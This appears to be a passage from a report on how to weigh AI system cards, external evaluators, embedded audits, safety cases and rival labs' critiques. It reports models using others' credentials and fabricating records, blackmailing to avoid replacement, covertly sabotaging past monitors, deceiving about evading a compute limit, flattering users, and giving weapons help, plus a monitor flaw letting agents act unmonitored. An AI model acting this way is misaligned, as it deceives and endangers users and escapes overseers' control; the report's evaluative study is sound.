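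Developers can also rely more on real use. Besides monitoring its own staff's work, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. This lets it compare models on the same realistic material before release. The method works less well for agents, because another AI model has to simulate their tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation.

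OpenAI also uses auditor agents with large computing budgets to look for failures too rare to appear in its other tests. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core part of its safety cases. One advantage for a release argument is that a determined search that finds no fault is better evidence than a routine test that finds none. Readers would still need to know how hard the auditor searched and whether it could find faults that researchers had planted.

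### Anthropic's recommendations and current cards

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on November 13, 2026, gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. It concedes that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", the company means the model scored better on tests someone built. Anthropic also says that such tests inform its decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy.

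Its advice on **validity** is to measure the behaviour that matters, not a convenient substitute. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but fail people in a crisis. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. In separate guidance on wellbeing tests, Anthropic adds that developers should test the product they make claims about, so a test run through the programming interface is a poor basis for claims about a consumer chatbot.

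System cards still fall short on validity, mainly because of evaluation awareness. If a model recognises a test, its score may measure how it behaves when tested rather than how it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic's own card for Mythos 5.2, published four days before the advice, includes figures for how common this awareness was but no usable estimate of its effect.

The leading developers do better at testing **long conversations**. Anthropic points out that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may answer the first message well but go wrong by the fifth. Automated audits already include many turns, and OpenAI's agent tests involve long tasks, though OpenAI says it is still working to cover longer interactions.

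Anthropic also recommends **checking automated graders** against human experts. This matters most for the broad audits, where one AI model runs the conversation and another judges whether the target misbehaved. If the judge is too lenient, or has the same blind spots as the target, running thousands more sessions won't correct the error. The guidance on wellbeing tests asks developers to report how often the grader and the experts agree, and to consider grading with a different model. Without an agreement figure, readers can't tell how much of Mythos 5.2's rise to 43% came from the model rather than the judge.

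The last recommendation is to **state uncertainty** and document the test settings so that others can reproduce the result. Reuel and colleagues found that developers need to document settings much better. Confidence intervals are easier to supply, but a developer also has to say how far it expects the result to hold outside the test. It should report this in full on release day, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-6 Astra.

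Following the advice may sometimes conflict with running tests safely. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access. That was a sensible precaution, but a model that normally has internet access may detect that it is missing, and the developer learns less about what the model does online.

Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between how its models behave in tests and in real use. If OpenAI published that gap for each type of test, readers could begin to correct the scores in its next card. But the correction would be based on earlier models, so readers would have to assume that the new model responds to tests much as those did.

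## Weighing tests and reviews by outside evaluators

Developers design, run and grade most of the tests in their own cards, so when a card also cites a finding from an outside organisation, readers reasonably give it extra weight. But a card can use "external evaluation" to describe either a week of testing through an API or three months in the company's offices. The weight a finding deserves depends on what the evaluators could see, who paid them, and who decided what they could publish.

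### Four kinds of outside evidence

**A short test of the model** needs little more than access to it. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and answers to a questionnaire about key claims. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post reporting the results. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but developers give it access to their models and free tokens to run them, which it also uses for its own research. Governments can run such tests at public expense, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra.

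A short test can confirm what one checkpoint can do or how it behaves in the testers' scenarios, but it can't show how the developer trained the model or whether the filters described in the card cover all the traffic they should. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document of that name, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had previously missed, and changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one. Someone testing only the model would have had little chance of finding that gap.

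Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

**A review of the developer's argument** depends more on access to documents and staff than on access to the model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reviewers compared redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's case that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. They also used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews, and judged the redactions justified. OpenAI has outsiders conduct narrower "methodology reviews" of how it evaluates and interprets risk.

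Reviewers can confirm that a conclusion follows from the evidence, and that the redactions don't hide anything that would reverse it. They are less able to confirm that the evidence is complete, because the developer usually picks the documents. Reviewers' rights to publish vary. METR itself publishes its reviews of Anthropic. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, and needs the company's approval to publish.

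**Continuing access inside the company** lets evaluators follow up what they find. OpenAI tried this on a small scale from July 21 to August 11, 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

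Evaluators need this access to check a card's statement that the developer monitors its agents. But the public learned only part of the result. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the evaluators agreed to publish a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and if it did, the evaluators were not free to say so.

**A full audit** covers the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check developers' claims and compare their practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would include computing hardware, information security, internal deployment and how the company makes safety decisions. Auditors could then confirm that a safety committee saw the relevant results before approving a release, which testing the model cannot show. In other industries, the audited company usually pays for the audit,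 and Brundage and colleagues want to explore alternatives. They also propose giving the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summarised or redacted version to the public.

The closest thing to a full audit so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed each company's use of AI agents over a fixed month, regardless of what the company was releasing. But it examined only one of the many dangers a full audit would cover, that developers might lose control of such agents.

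### Why METR could doubt the argument and accept the conclusion

METR reviewed two chapters of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, publishing its review of the misalignment chapter on October 20 and its review of the chapter on automated AI research on November 5. Anthropic had rated both risks "low". In a heading in a thezvi post, Mowshowitz says METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

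An evaluator can reject a developer's argument and still accept its conclusion if other evidence supports it. METR found the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February report inadequate but shared the conclusion because of other evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found some of the supporting claims weak but agreed with the "very low" rating, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident.

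When a reviewer rejects an argument but accepts its conclusion, the conclusion rests on the reviewer's other grounds. METR has relied on its own tests and judgement, non-public material from Anthropic, and the lack of incidents. Readers can give METR's tests full credit as independent evidence. The non-public material deserves some credit because METR examined it critically, but it came from the company under review.

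The lack of incidents is harder to weigh. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, and that a dangerous model would have a 10% chance of causing a visible incident in its first few weeks. A few weeks without one would lower the reviewer's estimate only to about 4.5%. If the chance of a visible incident were 90%, the estimate would fall to about 0.5%. An early lack of incidents is therefore good evidence against clumsy misbehaviour, but not against patient sabotage, which would be designed not to show early.

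METR had far more information for the autumn work on automated research. KSL reports that METR received Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and read both the public August report and a private version. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic about risk, but it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" at Anthropic.

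Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this drawback but defended the redactions. He said the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a road map" for going faster. That is a better reason than most, since a safety review that sped up the whole industry would defeat its purpose. But the public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

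Timing also limits what the agreement can support. METR's reviews appeared about ten and twelve weeks after the August report. Anthropic released several models in between, so the reviews could not have informed those releases. They are evidence about a later card only to the extent that the new model resembles the ones reviewed. An earlier review might have been possible. In August, thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic's mission, could request an external review of the report but had not done so.

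METR (2026) published both its original review of the February report and an updated one, and told readers to rely on the original because it assessed the report as METR first received it. Other reviewers could copy this practice. If they publish only the final version, a developer can fix its argument after the criticism, and the argument can appear never to have needed fixing.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

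In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed having outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company too.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. This was an odd choice if independence was the aim. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

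The arrangement Anthropic announced with METR in mid-October is much stronger. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

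Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Readers therefore can't learn much from the phrase "Anthropic's outside evaluators," which covers all three tiers.

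OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on November 16. The terms below come from the announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on thezvi and, for Anthropic, from NDTV.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | People and time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
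| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | To publish what employees said, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Not specified | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second, broader assessment is still under discussion |
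| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Not specified | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Critics replied that evaluators with these terms are only partly embedded. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone at OpenAI who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of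 substance. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was now quietly abandoning. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams.

OpenAI answered that no standard for embedded evaluation exists yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that evaluators would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims being examined.

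The critics are right about the promise, because evaluators who could talk only to approved staff and could not read the company's messages would not have an employee's access. The restrictions also weaken the main advantage of being inside, which is hearing about problems that nobody thought to put in the scope. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so their work will provide little evidence of whether the company obeyed its rules for a release.

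The work can still help in judging a card. METR may set its own priorities within the training run, and could find failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Apollo's terms rule out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, and let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot. An evaluator with a narrow question and good access can settle one claim in a card better than a broad look at the company would.

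Anthropic's arrangement looks better in principle, but it had hardly been tried by the end of November. McCandlish said the METR reports of November 5 came from separate work, so they don't show how the embedded team will fare when it finds something embarrassing. The team may also be too small. Anthropic compares it to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined process, while six researchers will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

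### Assurance levels, audit cards and safety cases

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can give. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while those at the higher levels assume less and examine the whole organisation. Level 1 matches the best practice as of January 2026. At level 2, the stricter standard that the paper recommends for the leading developers, auditors also examine risks across the company. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

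So even a good auditor who issues a clean report today is assuming that the company did not set out to deceive. METR's access at Anthropic seems to approach level 2 in depth, but it is doubtful that six people can examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Under that rule, a developer could cite a review of its July models in a November card only if it showed that the reviewer's assumptions still held.

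An audit card, a more modest proposal, is a short statement attached to an evaluator's findings. It discloses what access the evaluator had and for how long, who paid, what other business the evaluator does with the developer, and who could change the text. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a rudimentary one, a note disclosing the non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's right of approval. A fuller card would also say whether OpenAI had used that right to change anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* comes closer by stating that, apart from the cases it marks, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can use an audit card to judge how much to discount the findings, and it takes almost no effort to write, though it doesn't make the evaluator independent.

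A safety case sets out the developer's reasoning as a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The four claims that Apollo will examine at OpenAI have this structure. Three are reasons to think that a model won't try to undermine its developer: training gave it no incentive to, demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, and it hasn't tried during internal use. The fourth is that any reasoning leading a model to such an attempt would be detectable.

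Laying the claims out like this shows where they depend on one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would try, and a 20% chance that its reasoning would escape detection. If the two are independent, the chance of an undetected attempt is 2%. But a model that is good at concealing its aims in tests is probably also good at concealing them in its reasoning. At worst, every model that would try would also escape detection, and the chance would be 10%. Readers can miss this dependence when a card reports each result in its own chapter, and a reviewer of a safety case should look for it first.

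A safety case can affect a release only if the developer writes it before deciding, lets outsiders challenge it, and makes whoever approves the release answer their objections. OpenAI says its embedded assessments will complement its safety cases, and Transluce's follow-on work is meant to include information on how test results feed into release decisions. Apollo is to publish its conclusions along with the questions it could not assess. None of this yet requires OpenAI to wait for an evaluator's answer.

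### Security, cost, capture and the supply of auditors

Developers worry that evaluators will leak their secrets or take them to a rival. The worry has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later systematically probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. In OpenAI's summer pilot, the evaluators had escorts on site and used company devices that never left the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of a team, or having an AI system summarise it. Measures like these address the fear of leaks without excluding evaluators. McCandlish's argument about a road map supports withholding details from the public, but not from evaluators.

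Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for its entire programme, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into AI safety over five years. Delay may cost a developer more than the evaluators' fees. Evaluators who already know the company's systems should need less time before each release, which favours giving them continuing access over arranging a new short test each time. The burden would be heavier for a small company, but its models will usually need less scrutiny.

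Capture is the more serious problem, because developers choose their evaluators. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even if it takes no money, and METR depends on developers for access. Goodfire's position is more awkward still. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, an offer Goodfire is said to have turned down, and Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. (Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain if developers have to admit more auditors.)

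METR's conduct so far gives some reassurance about its independence. It said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion, and it published its finding that Anthropic had understated its acceleration in the month when Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. The second example is weaker evidence of independence than the timing suggests, because investors may have liked hearing that Anthropic was moving faster than it had said.

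Qualified outside evaluators are scarce, and rules about conflicts of interest won't produce more of them. METR has a team inside Anthropic, is carrying out an assessment at OpenAI, and is investigating Anthropic's own incidents. Two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which by the investigators' own account have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, letting several organisations pool their expertise, and setting up a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. These measures will take time, and laws that require audits could create demand before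 there are enough people to meet it. Until then, evaluators will do the most good by checking the few claims that a release depends on, such as whether the filters for a model past a danger threshold hold up, rather than thinly reviewing the whole card.

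## What researchers at rival laboratories say about each other's cards

Few qualified evaluators work outside the AI companies, so many of the people best able to criticise a system card work for rival developers. They run much the same tests, so they know which settings make a model look good, which results are easy to get, and what a developer would normally report.

A researcher who criticises a competitor's card helps their own employer, whether or not they mean to. They also see little more than the public does, usually just the card and the model that customers use. Some may keep quiet because criticism could lead the rival to scrutinise their own employer's card, or because they may later want that company's cooperation or a job there. Nobody can count withheld criticisms, so silence from rivals is poor evidence that a card is sound.

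A rival's comment deserves more weight if outsiders can check it, or if it goes against the speaker's interest.

### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. The day before, its Grok chatbot had made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that nobody mentioned this during the hour-long launch, at which Musk described Grok 4 as "Ph.D. level in everything". If that were true, it would include virology and chemistry, and customers would have had good reason to ask for the results of weapons tests. xAI released the model without a system card.

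Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" in a thread that *AI #125* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces, though he said he had not wanted to post about a competitor. He complained that xAI had published no system card and no results from any safety or dangerous-capability test. He could not tell whether the company had done any safety training, because the model gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. He also said that its "companion mode" seemed to amplify the emotional dependence chatbots can already cause. He considered "MechaHitler" the smallest of these problems.

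Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI "reckless" for releasing Grok 4 without a system card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). His concern was that outsiders could not tell which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, or whether the results called for more safeguards. He also noted that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, which xAI had not documented.

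xAI did not tell Nolan whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied publicly that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. If he was right, anyone who had accused xAI of doing no testing was wrong. Barak's complaint about missing information still held, and so did Marks's questions.

The main complaints don't depend on trusting a competitor, because most of the evidence was public. Anyone could see that Grok 4 had no card, and any subscriber could try the model. A pseudonymous tester quoted in *AI #125* asked it how to make a nerve agent. It identified the request as dangerous and illegal, then gave pages of detailed instructions. xAI confirmed that the model had searched for Musk's views and said it had changed the prompts to stop this.

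Barak's comparison with the rest of the industry was less reliable. He wrote that every other leading laboratory at least published a card with some evaluations. This fairly described their usual practice, but his own employer had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier, and Google had been late in publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI had itself promised, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments.

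### What xAI published afterwards

In the Grok 4 card, dated six weeks after the launch, xAI divides the most serious risks into malicious use and loss of control, and says it follows its Risk Management Framework. The card let outsiders begin to answer Marks's question about which tests xAI ran. In one test, xAI gave Grok single requests that broke its safety policy, and another model judged whether Grok had complied with them.

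The August card was less useful for judging the July release. xAI had changed Grok 4's prompts since launch, so the card's refusal scores may not describe the model customers first used.

The answer to Marks's last question, whether the results called for more safeguards, depends on what xAI would have counted as a bad result. For misalignment, xAI's framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model could therefore pass xAI's test for loss of control without giving much reason to think that xAI would keep control of it. The post also calls the card disappointing but considers the framework the more serious problem.

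xAI kept publishing cards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, reuses the set of forbidden requests and gives figures for two versions of the model. The reasoning version answered 7% of the requests and the other version 5%. When the testers added a jailbreak to the user's message, the rates fell to 2% and 0%. An attack that makes a model refuse more often is a weak attack, so these figures say little about a determined attacker. The reasoning version also did worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with tools (14% against 4%). A rival who runs such tests would notice both points quickly. By August 2026 xAI was also correcting its cards in public. The change log of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists corrected results on four tests, including MASK and one on self-harm, five days after the card's original date.

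The critics may have prompted this, and the timing fits, but xAI had other reasons to act. It had made its Seoul promise long before Barak and Marks posted, and many other people were putting pressure on it after the "MechaHitler" episode.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, while xAI was preparing its launch, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their results on August 27.

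Each company tested the other's models through the ordinary developer interface, with some external safety filters relaxed so that they wouldn't block the tests. The results therefore describe the models, not ChatGPT or the Claude app. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) adds that Anthropic could not run tests that require a model's private reasoning, and left out o3-pro because Anthropic's tools didn't support it. The companies showed each other their results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

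| Test | Run by | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more careful | Added instructions encouraged the models to help |
| Blackmail in an invented company | Anthropic | o3 did it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic changed the scenarios for these two models, so the rates don't compare with others |
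| Sabotage without a monitor noticing | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded much more often | The software discarded hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% | A perfect score can't separate the models |
| Factual questions without web search | OpenAI | Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% | All the models do far better with search |
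| Scheming in 13 simulated tasks, 100 runs each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the two companies | OpenAI wrote most of the tasks to catch its own smaller models |

The most alarming results concerned misuse. An AI auditor held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns each, and a Claude model scored them, usually without being told which model it was judging. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with buying nuclear materials, making bombs and planning attacks on sporting events. A direct request was usually enough, though sometimes it took a flimsy excuse or several attempts. Bowman and colleagues point out that safeguards outside the models, which they did not test, might have stopped much of this in practice.

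Anthropic's own models did poorly on some of the tests. Excessive flattery was a problem in every model except o3. The most worrying form, in which a model gradually begins to encourage a user's apparent delusions, was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Bowman and colleagues also write that the Claude models posed a much greater absolute risk of covert sabotage, though they attribute most of the gap to their own tools. A company has no commercial reason to exaggerate such findings about its own products.

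OpenAI (2025) did something similar on jailbreaks. Its automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini on a set of 60 forbidden questions, each asked in about 20 ways. When OpenAI's researchers read the answers, they found that most of the gap came from grading errors. The grader had often counted a polite change of subject as compliance, and the Claude models changed the subject more often. Without this check, the published scores would have overstated the lead of OpenAI's reasoning models.

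### How the choice of tests can favour one side

An adversarial test written for one company's models can mislead when used on another company's models. Suppose models A and B each fail against 5% of all possible attacks, but for unrelated reasons. Testers collect 100 attacks that succeed against A, then try them on B. If A behaves consistently, it fails all 100, while B fails about five. B then looks 20 times as robust, although the two models are equally vulnerable overall.

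OpenAI built one of its tests roughly this way. People had searched for conversations that made particular models break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did very well, but OpenAI warns that they may have weaknesses that the test didn't cover. By the same reasoning, the scheming result may make Claude look better than it is. Claude models schemed at almost the same rate as OpenAI's, on tasks that OpenAI had mostly designed to catch scheming in its own models. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios are biased in the opposite direction, because Anthropic designed them around Claude's known faults.

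A rival can also choose what counts as a good result. On one set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, but o3 attempted nearly every question. A hypothetical model that answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets half right makes 15 errors. One that answers all 100 with the same accuracy makes 50 errors but gives 50 correct answers instead of 15. A developer that cares most about errors will prefer the first model, while one that cares most about usefulness will prefer the second.

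### What the exchange added to the companies' own cards

OpenAI says Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing priorities, but that some of Anthropic's tests went beyond the areas OpenAI concentrated on. These tested whether models report wrongdoing to outsiders, drift into spiritual language, or show other bizarre behaviour. Anthropic had first reported the whistleblowing in its Claude 4 card. The exchange showed that OpenAI's models occasionally did it too, so readers of the Claude card would have been wrong to think it unique to Claude.

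OpenAI's most useful addition was a comparison of how the models reasoned when they deceived someone. In one task, Opus 4 got round a limit on computing power. When questioned about it, the model planned in its reasoning to give a technical explanation that avoided admitting what it had done. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even as it misled people. This difference matters for any claim that developers can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. The comparison suits OpenAI, but the company printed excerpts from both models, so readers can judge some of the evidence themselves.

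Neither company assessed whether the other should have released its models. Both looked for worrying things the models might do, and did not estimate how often these would happen in real use. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", and took some comfort from the models having been in use for some time. The results were partly out of date when published because OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.

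Both companies called the exercise a pilot. Anthropic said it was happy with the precedent but expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of its testing, because it is hard to organise and each side is unfamiliar with the other's models. It preferred to publish its tests for anyone to use. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that August, over allegations that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms while building new GPT models. A rival can lose access for reasons unrelated to safety, so the case for releasing a model shouldn't depend on that access.

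### A dispute about the tests themselves

Rivals can also challenge the methods behind a card. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised much of the research on scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind said that most such papers "skip basic scientific rigor" and interpret cherry-picked results. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports this criticism alongside a defence by Evan Hubinger, who worked on Anthropic's blackmail study. He said Anthropic had stated "front-and-centre" that the behaviour came from a stress test and did not represent normal use.

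Krier's employer had an interest in this criticism, since Google's models had also resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's study. But the institute, which sells no models, made a similar criticism, so readers needn't dismiss Krier's as rivalry. The institute also said its objections did not apply to every paper. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the researchers had kept closing off the model's harmless options until blackmail looked like the best way to avoid replacement, though the model could still accept being replaced. So, like an automated audit, the study shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

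### Praising a card without accepting its conclusion

Someone can admire a developer's openness and still think it drew the wrong conclusion, though readers often treat praise for a card as support for the release. An exchange about the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, which thezvi reproduces, separates the two judgments. Nate Soares, who had no competing product to sell, is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. He was talking with Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who had helped draft the card.

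Soares objected to Anthropic calling the model its best-aligned so far. Earlier versions had shown signs of strategic thinking towards unwanted actions. He argued that these signs were a warning and that Anthropic had trained them away without understanding their cause. Thomas replied that the card was fairly clear that current methods would not be good enough for superhuman AI. Soares then said he appreciated the card's bluntness and was glad Anthropic was reporting these things, but he would not call the model "even slightly" aligned.

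He suggested adding a disclaimer that nobody knows what happens inside the model, that complex internals govern its behaviour in ways people don't understand, and that modest changes in its options could plausibly change its behaviour radically. Thomas said he agreed with these three claims about 50%, 75% and 40% respectively. They therefore disagreed about the evidence as well as the wording, so a more candid card would not have settled the matter.

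Thomas also said that his early drafts were blunter and that, with more time, he would have pushed for somewhat different language. He stressed that he had only a small part in the card's overall message, so this doesn't show that Anthropic suppressed a warning. But it does mean that a card's tone depends partly on editing and deadlines, so readers should give more weight to the results than to the wording.

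### Altman and Zarkesh on trust between the companies

On November 18, 2026, an interviewer asked Sam Altman about Anthropic's safety practices. TheWrap quotes him as saying, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." He called for shared safety standards and more openness among competitors.

The timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic was due to begin trading on the stock market the next day. Altman also had few good alternatives, since a "yes" would have endorsed his main competitor and a "no" would have started a fight in which he might have needed evidence. We can therefore learn almost nothing from his answer about whether Anthropic is safe. It is more interesting as a comment on disclosure, because Anthropic had published a new card nine days earlier and a detailed risk report in August, yet the head of OpenAI still claimed not to know. Perhaps he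 hadn't read them closely, but a card describes a model, and much of what Altman would need to know is how the company behaves when it isn't preparing a public document. His remark also suggests that the 2025 exchange had not become a regular way for the two companies to learn about each other's practices.

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to his old colleagues that Anthropic can't easily lead other laboratories by example after alienating them. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reports that he criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for referring dismissively to a major safety disclosure by OpenAI. Zarkesh said conversations since leaving Anthropic had changed his mind about OpenAI, and that he had been "far too cynical" about its chief executive, Sam Altman. He also praised Anthropic's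 research and policy work and Amodei's concern as a leader.

One former employee's letter can't establish how OpenAI's staff react to Anthropic's cards. There is also some evidence against his view, since xAI began publishing cards after public criticism from people at companies with which it did not have close relations. But public criticism works best on something outsiders can see, such as a missing document. Getting a rival to adopt a better test, or to admit a fault that nobody else has found, probably takes more goodwill. If a company expects its competitors to sneer at a disclosure, its lawyers and publicists have another reason to argue for leaving it out.

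### Criticising poor cards without rewarding silence

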